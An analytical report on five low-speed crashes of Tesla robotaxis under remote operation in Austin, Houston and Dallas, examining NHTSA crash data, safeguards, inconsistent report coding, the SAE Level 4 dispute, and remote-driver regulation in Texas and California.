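A speed cap limits the damage and shortens the stopping distance. A car at 10 mph has less than a sixth of the energy it would have at 25 mph. With the delay and reaction time from the example, it needs 7.8 metres to stop at 10 mph and about 1.2 metres at 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's unused recovery tool. But a car at 2 mph takes ten seconds to cross a 30-foot-wide street, blocking traffic for longer than it would under a higher cap. A cap also doesn't help the operator see objects. Electrek reported that in May 2026 a remotely operated Tesla in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

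Both Austin operators started from a standstill. A stationary start gives an operator time to look around and prevents accidents in which the operator takes over a moving car without knowing what is ahead, but it has no effect on what happens once the car moves.

Checking the connection should prevent an operator from driving over a link that is already bad. Tesla does not make clear in its letter to Markey whether the system checks only at the start or before every command. Checking before every command would also catch a link that fails during the drive, but the system would then have to brake the moving car as well as refuse new commands. Hans and Adamy describe such a fallback, in which excessive latency can trigger a move to a minimal risk condition.

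Better displays could help with some of the other problems. Vay's screens show the car's planned path with an extra metre on either side, which makes a narrow gap easier to judge. Musicant and colleagues studied a predictive display, which shows the car's estimated current position to make up for the video delay. A predictive display would do little to help an operator who has not noticed an obstacle.

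Automatic braking is the safeguard best suited to the Austin crashes because it would not depend on the operator's view or the network. Tesla has not said whether its automated driving system (ADS) can override a remote driver's command and brake. Tesla did not include collision avoidance in the safeguards listed in its letter, but the list may be incomplete. The ADS must grant the operator access, so at least part of it is running when the remote drive begins.

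Markey's office counted Tesla among the companies that promised their software would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter contains no such promise, though Tesla may have made one in later correspondence. Either way, a promise about advice would not establish what happens when a person has direct control.

The crashes are weak evidence about whether automatic braking was active. The January car hit the barricade at close to the maximum speed, so if it was, it either failed to detect the barricade or acted too late. Either is plausible, because the ADS has also hit a chain, a trailer hitch and a pole while driving by itself.

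Tesla may also have a reason to restrict automatic braking during a remote drive. Operators often take over because the software will not move the car, sometimes because it has wrongly classified something like an empty bag as a solid obstacle. If the software could always stop the car, the operator could not get it past the bag. As a compromise, the operator could be allowed to override the software's assessment of a route, but the car would still brake when a solid object was within a metre or two. At 9 mph a car needs 1.6 metres to stop, so the system would have to detect the object at about two metres and brake almost at once. That might have prevented both Austin crashes if the sensors had detected the fence and the barricade, but it would not have helped with a stump that the sensors could not detect.

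## May to November 2026: cars without monitors and three more crashes

Both Austin crashes under remote driving happened with a safety monitor on board. During 2026 Tesla ran more of its robotaxis without monitors, and between May and August three Model Ys hit something while a remote operator was helping or driving them. All three crashes were slower than the first two, and Tesla reported no injuries. They are the first crashes that Tesla marked as remote in a coded field of its reports.

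### More cars without monitors, and the Cybercab

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead. Potter's August article, *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, reports that only 14 cars ran unsupervised in June, down from 25. It also describes how a Model Y carrying passengers but no monitor pushed through flexible bollards at a curb in Austin. The 380,000 unsupervised miles that Tesla announced in July covered six cities in two states.

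If Motorhead's figure of nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September is right, the fleet drove some 23,000 miles a day and must have grown quickly beyond fourteen cars. To cover that distance, fourteen cars would each have had to average nearly 70 mph around the clock. At 150 miles per car per day, it would take about 150 cars.

On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, to its robotaxi service. Musk sent dozens of the cars onto the streets of Austin and held a launch event for invited guests, Condon (2026) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*. By then the service also offered rides in five other cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla at first stopped Cybercab rides at 11 p.m. but later offered robotaxi rides around the clock in all its cities, according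 to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

If a Model Y stops in a bad place, a field worker can get in and drive it away. A Cybercab has no built-in manual controls, so someone has to move it remotely or tow it, unless the worker brings controls to plug in. NHTSA describes the car as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, which leaves that possibility open. Motorhead's article includes a video of an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator, so the cars do have a link to Tesla's remote staff. But all five crashes involving remote operators happened in Model Ys, before the Cybercab launch.

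### Houston, May 2026: a hidden tree stump

The third crash happened at 2:26 p.m. on a clear day in May, about a month after Tesla started its Houston service with a handful of cars. A Model Y with no passengers had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. According to Tesla's narrative, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope while the automated driving system (ADS) "was being supported remotely". A remote operator kept trying to recover it, and the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The car did not need a tow, and no air bag deployed.

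Tesla's account leaves some doubt about who was driving. In the January narrative, Tesla wrote that a "teleoperator took over vehicle control", but here it wrote of a "remote assistance operator" who "continued to recover the vehicle", and mentioned no takeover. The operator may have been driving all along, or may have taken control only to get the car off the grass after the ADS drove onto the slope while following a path the operator had suggested. The operator could also have used the nudge command, which moves a car a short distance at low speed.

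A remote operator was most likely driving in this case, though the evidence is weaker than in the two Austin crashes. Tesla wrote of the operator that "they made contact with a hidden tree stump", and people do not usually write that way about someone who has only suggested a route. Tesla also entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the field for the type of driver or operator. Electrek concludes from this entry that a person elsewhere was driving, but NHTSA also uses the code for remote staff who can only give advice.

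The operator's failure to avoid the stump may be partly excusable, because a driver in the car might not have seen it in the grass either, and the damage at 2 mph was slight. The car's presence on the slope is harder to explain. The road may have been too narrow to turn around in, but Tesla did not say so, and reversing out might have avoided the grass. Tesla also reported that the car was inside its operational design domain, so the software should have been able to drive on this dead-end residential road in clear weather.

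Electrek writes that Waymo's description of its unused recovery tool, which also moves a stuck car at 2 mph, matches the Houston crash scenario almost exactly. The speed matches, but Waymo's tool is only for moving a car out of a traffic lane at a fixed steering angle. Getting out of a dead end takes more steering and more judgment.

### Dallas and Austin, August 2026: an SUV and a dumpster

Two more crashes appeared in NHTSA's data in the autumn. Lambert (2026) described them on 15 October in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*. Lambert calls the data NHTSA's September release, though the agency usually waits until mid-October to publish reports received up to mid-September.

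In Dallas (report 13781-16678), a Model Y had stopped on a residential street with a concrete mixer truck on its right and a parked SUV on its left. A remote operator took control and drove the car forward, and it touched the SUV at about 0.40 mph. The Model Y had no passengers.

At that speed a car moves 18 centimetres a second. With the 0.3-second delay and one-second reaction time assumed earlier, the operator would need about 24 centimetres to stop, only five of them because of the delay. Five centimetres could matter in a gap this tight, but judging the clearance on a screen was probably the bigger problem. The operator seems to have been careful, since Tesla allows up to 10 mph.

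Tesla did not explain why the car had stopped. If the ADS stopped because it calculated that the gap was too narrow, it was correct, at least for a car under remote control. The operator might have done better to wait for the mixer truck to leave. But a robotaxi stuck in the middle of a street blocks other people, and Tesla did not say how long the truck had been there or whether traffic was building up.

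The Austin crash (report 13781-16679) was similar. A Model Y was going straight through an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Tesla wrote that a remote operator "was in control". Again there were no passengers. As Motorhead points out, this is the only one of the five narratives that gives no reason for the operator's involvement. The alley may have been the reason. In January the ADS had touched a utility pole while reversing out of a blocked alley by itself, so both the software and the remote operators have had trouble with narrow spaces.

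Nobody appears to have been on board in any of the three later crashes, so nobody could have shouted a warning or pressed the brake. Tesla entered the "Remote" code for all three, and NHTSA's form has a separate code for cars with both an in-vehicle and a remote operator. If Tesla was still following the rule it had described to Senator Markey, that remote staff step in only when the ADS or a rider requests it, the ADS must have made the request each time.

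None of the robotaxis in the five crashes had a passenger. This could be chance, since the robotaxi also had no passengers in nine of the other 15 crashes up to March 2026. At that rate, all five cars would have no passengers about 8% of the time. Tesla may also prefer not to drive a car remotely with a customer inside, though its letter to Markey contains no such rule.

Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds repeats the point. This is true but almost uninformative, because companies file these reports only when there has been a crash. A takeover that ended safely would not appear in them.

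### Five crashes, coded in different ways

The table brings together the five crashes. The last column shows what Tesla entered in the field for the type of driver or operator.

| Crash | Report number | Speed | Object hit | Why the operator stepped in | Operator field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 13781-11459 | 8 mph | Metal fence | ADS did not move forward; monitor asked for support | No remote operator |
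| January 2026, Austin | 13781-14043 | 9 mph | Construction barricade | Monitor asked for help with navigation | No remote operator |
| May 2026, Houston | 13781-15395 | 2 mph | Hidden tree stump | Car needed help out of a dead-end road | Remote |
| August 2026, Dallas | 13781-16678 | 0.40 mph | Parked SUV | Car had stopped between a truck and the SUV | Remote |
| August 2026, Austin | 13781-16679 | 1 mph | Dumpster | Not stated | Remote |

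Tesla seems to have named a remote operator only when no monitor was in the car. It named none in the two crashes with a monitor on board and one in each of the three without. Perhaps the staff who fill in the forms considered the monitor responsible for the car and named the remote operator only when there was no monitor to name. That would be an innocent mistake, but the entries would still be wrong. Tesla could have corrected the January entry when it refiled that report, but Platform Aeronaut's copy of the new version names no remote operator.

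Tesla listed the ADS as engaged in all five reports. Either the software was on at some point in the 30 seconds before each impact, or Tesla treats it as engaged throughout a remote session. The Houston crash slightly favours the second explanation. The operator helped the car along the road and, after it went onto the slope, continued the recovery until it hit the stump. If the ADS was on during the last 30 seconds and then switched off, all of this had to fit within that time. A car moving at 2 mph covers only 88 feet in 30 seconds, so the events would have had to happen quickly, or partly at a higher speed.

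#### Searching NHTSA's file

These entries cause trouble for anyone who searches NHTSA's file for crashes under remote driving, because no single filter finds all five without also returning many others:

- **ADS engaged.** This returns all five, mixed in with the crashes in which the software was driving.
- **Remote operator.** This returns only the three crashes from 2026 without a monitor. It could also return crashes at other companies in which remote staff only gave advice.
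- **Words in the narrative.** Tesla has changed its vocabulary. A search for "teleoperator" finds the January crash but misses Houston, where Tesla wrote "remote assistance operator", and Dallas, where it wrote "remote support operator". A search for "remote" finds Houston and Dallas but misses January.

Wiacek (2026) uses the first of these filters in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation published by NHTSA that analyses 1,493 crashes in which the ADS was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. A few remotely driven Teslas would hardly affect the results for a group that size. They matter much more in an analysis of Tesla alone, where they account for five of 43 crashes, or about one in nine.

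The safest way to find crashes under remote control is to read every Tesla narrative, which is still feasible with a few dozen short texts. Even then, a reader will miss any such crash if Tesla doesn't mention the remote operator.

Motorhead also looked at the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none that describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This fits what both companies told Markey about their staff. The comparison depends on companies describing remote driving when it occurs, but Waymo and Zoox have published detailed narratives for years, so an omission on that scale would be surprising.

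### Forty-three crashes by November

In November, the newsletter Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead's writer, Brad Munchen, is a critic of Tesla, so the count is worth checking against NHTSA's records.

In May 2026, besides the Houston crash, a robotaxi in Dallas turned into a parking lot entrance at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain, according to Electrek. A robotaxi in Austin had done almost the same thing in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400* (2026) describes the third crash in May, in which a construction truck in Austin stopped abruptly on a street narrowed by parked cars, then reversed into the robotaxi behind it.

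Other drivers appear to have caused all three crashes in June:

- In an Austin parking lot, an SUV reversed into the front of a robotaxi with one passenger on board. Tesla wrote that its car had come to a stop, but coded it as "Backing". Electrek suggests that it may have been trying to get out of the way.
- In a Dallas alley, a parked car reversed into a robotaxi that had pulled over, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15808* (2026).
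- At an Austin junction, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then a robotaxi waiting at a red arrow, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809* (2026).

The check is rougher for later months. Motorhead's figures imply 37 crashes by the end of August, while Lambert counted 36 reports in the data available in October. A single late report would explain the difference. Loynds, citing a November article by Electrek, gives a total of more than 40.

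Motorhead also lists a driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. This matches a September report from Dallas in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported having sought medical care. The wording suggests that Tesla received a claim rather than that an ambulance came to the scene, but the case is still more serious than any of the five involving remote operators.

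The total of 43 therefore looks sound as a count of Tesla's reports. Motorhead and Electrek took their numbers from the same file, so their agreement does not show that Tesla reported every crash.

The split between cars with and without monitors is less certain. In the Houston narrative, Tesla wrote that the car had no passenger but did not say whether it had a monitor. Readers have to infer that from the operator field, which Tesla has not filled in reliably. Motorhead's figure of 24 is plausible, but a few crashes could be in the wrong group.

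Loynds reports eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved the fully autonomous cars in Austin. The other four, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa, involved cars that had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a person supervising. The robotaxi total could change by several crashes depending on whether supervised Cybercabs count as robotaxis. Loynds also mentions remote operators, but the example given, the SUV hit at 0.40 mph, is the Dallas crash, which involved a Model Y rather than a Cybercab.

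### NHTSA's inquiries in autumn 2026

NHTSA opened two inquiries into the robotaxi service that autumn, neither of them about remote driving. One examines how Tesla certified the Cybercab, and the other examines an allegation of speeding near schools.

#### The Cybercab's certification

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA can check afterwards. NHTSA opened such a check, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on 3 September, the day the first Cybercabs went into service. The agency wants to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, in particular how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to a car without manual controls.

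A company that cannot meet federal safety standards can ask for an exemption, but the law then limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* explains. In 2022, Amazon's Zoox certified that its own car, which has no manual controls, met the standards. After a dispute with NHTSA that lasted about two years, it agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. Tesla argues that the Cybercab already complies and needs no exemption. NHTSA was rewriting the standards to suit automated cars, but said that the existing ones remained in force until it finished.

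Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions by early November, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Six months after releasing its robotaxi narratives, Tesla was still keeping other safety filings from the public. Technical data on a new car is more plausibly a trade secret than a description of a car hitting a fence, but it is hard to see why all 21 answers would need to be withheld in full.

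The audit could cover remote driving indirectly. NHTSA included "related issues" in its scope, which might include how to move a car that has no pedals after it fails. But the agency does not mention remote operators in its opening document, and it is mainly asking whether the car meets the equipment standards.

#### Speeding in school zones

The second inquiry began with a petition that NHTSA received on 23 September. The petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones with the ADS engaged, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four reports of the problem, three of them from social media, and no crashes.

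A remote driver is unlikely to be responsible here, because Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph and school-zone limits are usually 15 to 25 mph. If the allegation is true, the fault lies with the software or with Tesla's instructions to it.

NHTSA's fleet estimates in these two documents are too rough to use for calculating crash rates. In September it estimated that there were 1,000 Cybercabs, and in October it gave the same figure for Cybercabs and Model Y robotaxis combined.

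#### No known inquiry into remote driving

Condon lists three other federal investigations of Tesla's driving software. They concern crashes in poor visibility, cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and the late crash reports that NHTSA had been auditing since 2025. None of them is about remote driving either. Markey had asked NHTSA in March to investigate the companies' remote operations, but the agency does not appear to have announced an investigation in response.

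NHTSA may have had reasons to put other problems first. The five crashes happened at low speed and caused one reported minor injury, while the investigation of crashes in poor visibility covers a pedestrian's death. But even without a full investigation, NHTSA could learn a good deal about remote driving by asking Tesla for its logs and video of these five sessions.

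## How far Tesla relies on remote drivers

Nobody outside Tesla knows how often its operators drive the robotaxis. The crash reports don't show this because they include only takeovers that ended in a crash. Lambert would have found the same takeovers in them even if operators had also moved thousands of stuck cars without a collision.

### The missing number of takeovers

Judging how risky a takeover is requires knowing how many there were. Five crashes would be a rate of 1% in 500 takeovers but 0.01% in 50,000.

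The table shows what such totals would mean on the road. It assumes the fleet has driven 2.8 million miles, based on adding Electrek's estimate of 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026 to Motorhead's figure of nearly 2 million driverless miles through September. Both figures are rough, and together they leave out miles driven after mid-January by cars that still carried monitors. The last column assumes each car drives 150 miles per day.

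| Total takeovers | Takeovers ending in a crash | Distance between takeovers | How often for one car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 5,600 miles | Every five weeks |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 560 miles | Every four days |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 56 miles | Nearly three times a day |

With only five crashes, each percentage could be off by a factor of two or three by chance. Tesla calls remote driving rare, which fits 500 takeovers much better than 50,000. But if there were only 500, about one in 100 ended with the car hitting something. The operators' crash rate would be low only if they took over much more often than Tesla's description suggests.

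The reports allow a rough comparison per mile. Remote operators were involved in five of Tesla's 43 crashes, or 12%. If they crashed as often per mile as the software, they drove roughly 12% of the miles. Allowing for chance, the share could be anywhere from 4% to 25%. Even 4% is one mile in 25, driven at no more than 10 mph, which few people would call rare. If the operators drove only 1% of the miles and were as safe per mile as the software, the probability that they would be involved in five or more of the 43 crashes would be less than 1 in 10,000.

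So either the operators drive much more than Tesla suggests, or the cars crash more often per mile under remote control. The second is more likely, but a higher crash rate wouldn't prove that the operators are bad drivers. They take over where the software can't proceed, such as in the gap between a mixer truck and a parked SUV, while the software's mileage includes all the easy driving. A person in the driver's seat would probably also have more minor collisions per mile in those places than on easy roads.

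### Evidence on how often operators drive

The most direct evidence is Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, where the company wrote that its vehicles "are not remotely driven under normal operations" and that operators take direct control only "in rare cases". Tesla has good reason not to lie to a senator, but "rare" is too vague to test. It could mean rare per mile, per trip or per request for help. If there are many requests a day, operators could still do a lot of remote driving while taking control in only a small share of them.

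Tesla also told Senator Edward J. Markey that its weekly audits assess "remote recovery metrics", so it has some measure of how these sessions go, but it has not published the results. In its report on the seven companies, Markey's office cites later correspondence with May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox, but for Tesla it cites only the original letter.

Tesla has given no staffing figures, though they would help only a little. A headcount would set only an upper limit on remote driving, because the same operators also talk to riders and advise the software. Similarly, job advertisements can show that a company is hiring remote operators, but not how much of a shift they spend driving.

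The claim of "zero notable incidents" that Tesla's AI chief made to investors in July 2026 also doesn't show how often remote drivers take over. It was about crashes, and Tesla had already reported the Houston tree-stump crash by then.

Bystander videos and rider accounts are even weaker evidence of remote driving. Motorhead's video of a police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator does not show anyone driving the car remotely. Riders cannot easily tell whether an operator is steering or only advising.

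The crash narratives are the best source on when operators take over. According to Motorhead, four of the five describe a car that had stopped or could not proceed. The narratives also show that remote driving was more than a temporary measure for the launch. Operators were still driving cars in August 2026, more than a year after the fence crash, and by then had done so in three cities. This is good evidence that Tesla's service depends on remote driving to some extent, though it gives little indication of how much.

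### The dispute over Level 4

Critics argue that a car is not fully autonomous if it needs a remote driver to continue its trip. Tesla's defenders can reply that a Level 4 car has to stop safely without human help, and that moving it afterwards is a separate matter. Both sides can find support in SAE International's standard J3016.

The dispute is over the "fallback", SAE International's term for the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain (ODD). A Level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system can instead prompt a person, who may be remote, to take over.

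#### The case against Tesla

The passage that best supports the critics classifies a system as Level 3 if it "occasionally relies on a remote fallback-ready user to perform the fallback". Under that wording, Tesla could not keep the Level 4 label merely by showing that remote driving is rare.

They can also cite the SAE International interview in which Barbara Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi that is at Level 3 if a remote driver steers it past a double-parked vehicle. The Dallas car stuck between a truck and an SUV was in much the same position.

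#### The case for Tesla

The standard also has an example that favours Tesla. A Level 4 delivery vehicle on a closed campus fails and parks at the roadside, and a remote driver then takes it back to its yard. The vehicle still counts as Level 4 because it had parked safely before anyone took over. In another note, SAE International allows a remote driver to perform the fallback for a Level 4 vehicle, provided the vehicle can also do so itself.

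Tesla's rules fit this example fairly well, because an operator can take control only once the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and so doesn't have to take over while the car is driving in traffic.

But the campus vehicle had broken down, and none of the five Tesla narratives mentions a breakdown. Tesla also reported that the January and Houston cars were inside their ODD. SAE International lists three occasions when a person might temporarily drive a vehicle designed for driverless operation: a brief departure from the ODD, a system failure, and movements in a yard. A working car stuck on an ordinary street fits none of them. The list may not be exhaustive, but it offers less justification for Tesla's remote driving than the campus example suggests.

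The standard describes remote assistance, not remote driving, for situations that the automated driving system (ADS) "cannot manage". It also defines Level 4 as driving "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". If Tesla designed its service expecting people to sometimes drive its cars out of dead ends, it is hard to say that the ADS performs the entire driving task in those situations.

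The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argued that "minimal risk condition", the term for a safe stop, is ambiguous. SAE International defines it as a stop that follows the fallback. On a strict reading of that definition, a car that merely halts behind an obstacle has not reached a minimal risk condition, because it never began a fallback. Neither the passage about remote fallback-ready users nor the campus example would then apply to it.

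#### What would settle it

The crashes cannot settle the dispute over the system's automation level, because a level describes how the manufacturer designed the system. SAE International says a role depends on the design and "not necessarily" on how anyone actually performs. For example, a Level 5 system remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. SAE also says no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. Outsiders would need Tesla's design documents to learn whether the software always makes the safe stop and whether Tesla expected operators to drive inside the operational design domain (ODD).

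On the available evidence, Tesla can defend the Level 4 label only if its software always reaches a safe stop before a remote driver takes over and the list of exceptions in SAE International's standard is read generously. The label is a poor guide to safety in any case, and SAE warns against concluding that a system is unsafe because it turns out to be Level 3.

The Level 4 label also doesn't apply while a remote operator is steering. The levels apply to whichever system is driving at a given moment, and the standard's table of roles has no remote driver alongside an engaged Level 4 system. Tesla entered "engaged" in all five reports, which is consistent with the standard only if the entry refers to the seconds before the takeover.

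Tesla called its service "fully autonomous" in the letter, which is harder to defend. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. It prefers "cooperative" for a system that needs to communicate with others for important functions. The critics are right about Tesla by that usage, but the same criticism applies to Waymo whenever its cars depend on a remote agent's advice to continue.

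### The comparison with Waymo and Zoox

Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. If it were as common in those reports as in Tesla's, about 310 would describe it. The difference is too large to be chance, but company policy can explain it, since neither Waymo nor Zoox lets its remote staff drive.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whose software gets stuck more often. Waymo and Zoox cars also request remote help, and if bad advice contributed to a crash, the ADS would still have been driving. Motorhead fairly concludes that Tesla's cars need remote drivers where the software fails, but the same count doesn't show that the other companies' software works in such places.

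The count shows that a large robotaxi service can operate without remote driving. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, about twice the total distance Motorhead estimates Tesla's driverless cars had covered through September. Tesla had alternatives when it chose remote driving as a way to recover cars.

Those alternatives can cause problems that don't appear in crash reports. A car that waits in a traffic lane for a field worker may hold up a bus or an ambulance, but NHTSA gets no crash report unless someone hits the car. If a remote operator tries to move the car and it touches a dumpster, the company has to report a crash. This makes remote driving look worse in the data than leaving the car where it is.

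A fairer comparison would count stuck cars as well as crashes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles now has a suitable category, "vehicle immobilization," for a driverless car that stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. Counting these cases would treat Tesla's remote drives and Waymo's field staff visits alike, but it would miss cars stuck outside a traffic lane. Tesla also has no permission to offer paid driverless rides in California.

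### Who counts as the driver in Texas and California

All five crashes happened in Texas. In 2017, the state decided that the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator under traffic law while the system is engaged, even if the owner is not in the car. Otherwise, under the Texas Transportation Code, the operator is the person who drives or has physical control of the vehicle.

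These rules leave some doubt about who is operating the car during a remote drive. If the ADS is off, the remote worker looks like the operator and would be answerable for a traffic offence, but if the ADS counts as engaged throughout, responsibility may fall on the company. Tesla's "engaged" entries do not settle this, because NHTSA's definition is meant for crash reporting and does not bind a Texas court. The doubt matters less for licensing, because Tesla requires every operator to hold a US driver's licence.

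California regulates remote drivers directly. It approved new rules on 28 April 2026, as announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules' definitions of a remote driver and a remote assistant follow J3016, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The two jobs carry different requirements. A remote assistant needs training, certification by the company for each type of request, and a valid driver's licence. A remote driver also needs a Remote Driver Permit, and the California DMV sets further conditions:

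- The driver must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone.
- The driver must have no conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the previous ten years.
- The company must tell the DMV which driving tasks it may assign, when remote driving may occur and how it will limit fatigue.
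- The driver must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there.

Tesla's own rules match some of California's permit conditions, including the three years with a licence. Under the condition on at-fault crashes, California might refuse a permit to the operator in a case like the July 2025 fence crash, if that person was at fault. Tesla reported a minor injury in that crash.

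California also requires information that Tesla did not give Markey. An applicant for a driverless testing permit must describe the average and maximum latency between the car and its remote assistants, and how it tested that the service can handle those delays. It must also supply photographs of the screens and controls that remote staff use. Applicants submit this information to the regulator, so the public may not see it.

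These requirements come from the testing rules. The California DMV's draft rules for commercial service (2025) applied the same requirements to remote drivers, and its adopted rules use the same definitions. The rules concern cars on California's roads, so they probably do not cover an operator in Palo Alto who is driving a car in Austin.

### Federal rules

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote operations. NHTSA's reporting order applies only after a crash and does not limit who may drive remotely, how fast, or over what connection. Markey's bill would fill only part of this gap.

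NHTSA can impose conditions when it exempts a company from vehicle standards. In its letter to Markey, Zoox wrote that its federal demonstration exemption expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Tesla says the Cybercab needs no exemption. If NHTSA accepts that, it will lose an easy way to set similar conditions for Tesla's remote drivers.

### Cars without a steering wheel

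Remote driving mainly saves time when a Model Y gets stuck, because somebody could get in and drive the car away. If a Cybercab gets stuck and advice does not get it moving, remote driving may be the only alternative to towing.

California's regulators expect remote drivers to support cars that have no manual controls. When the California DMV explains its definition of an immobilized vehicle, it describes a person driving a car that has manual controls and a remote driver supporting a car that has none.

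Zoox's robotaxi, like Tesla's Cybercab, has no manual controls, but Zoox's remote staff only give advice and do not drive it. Tesla could adopt the same limit for the Cybercab, but it would then have to send someone to every car that the software failed to move.
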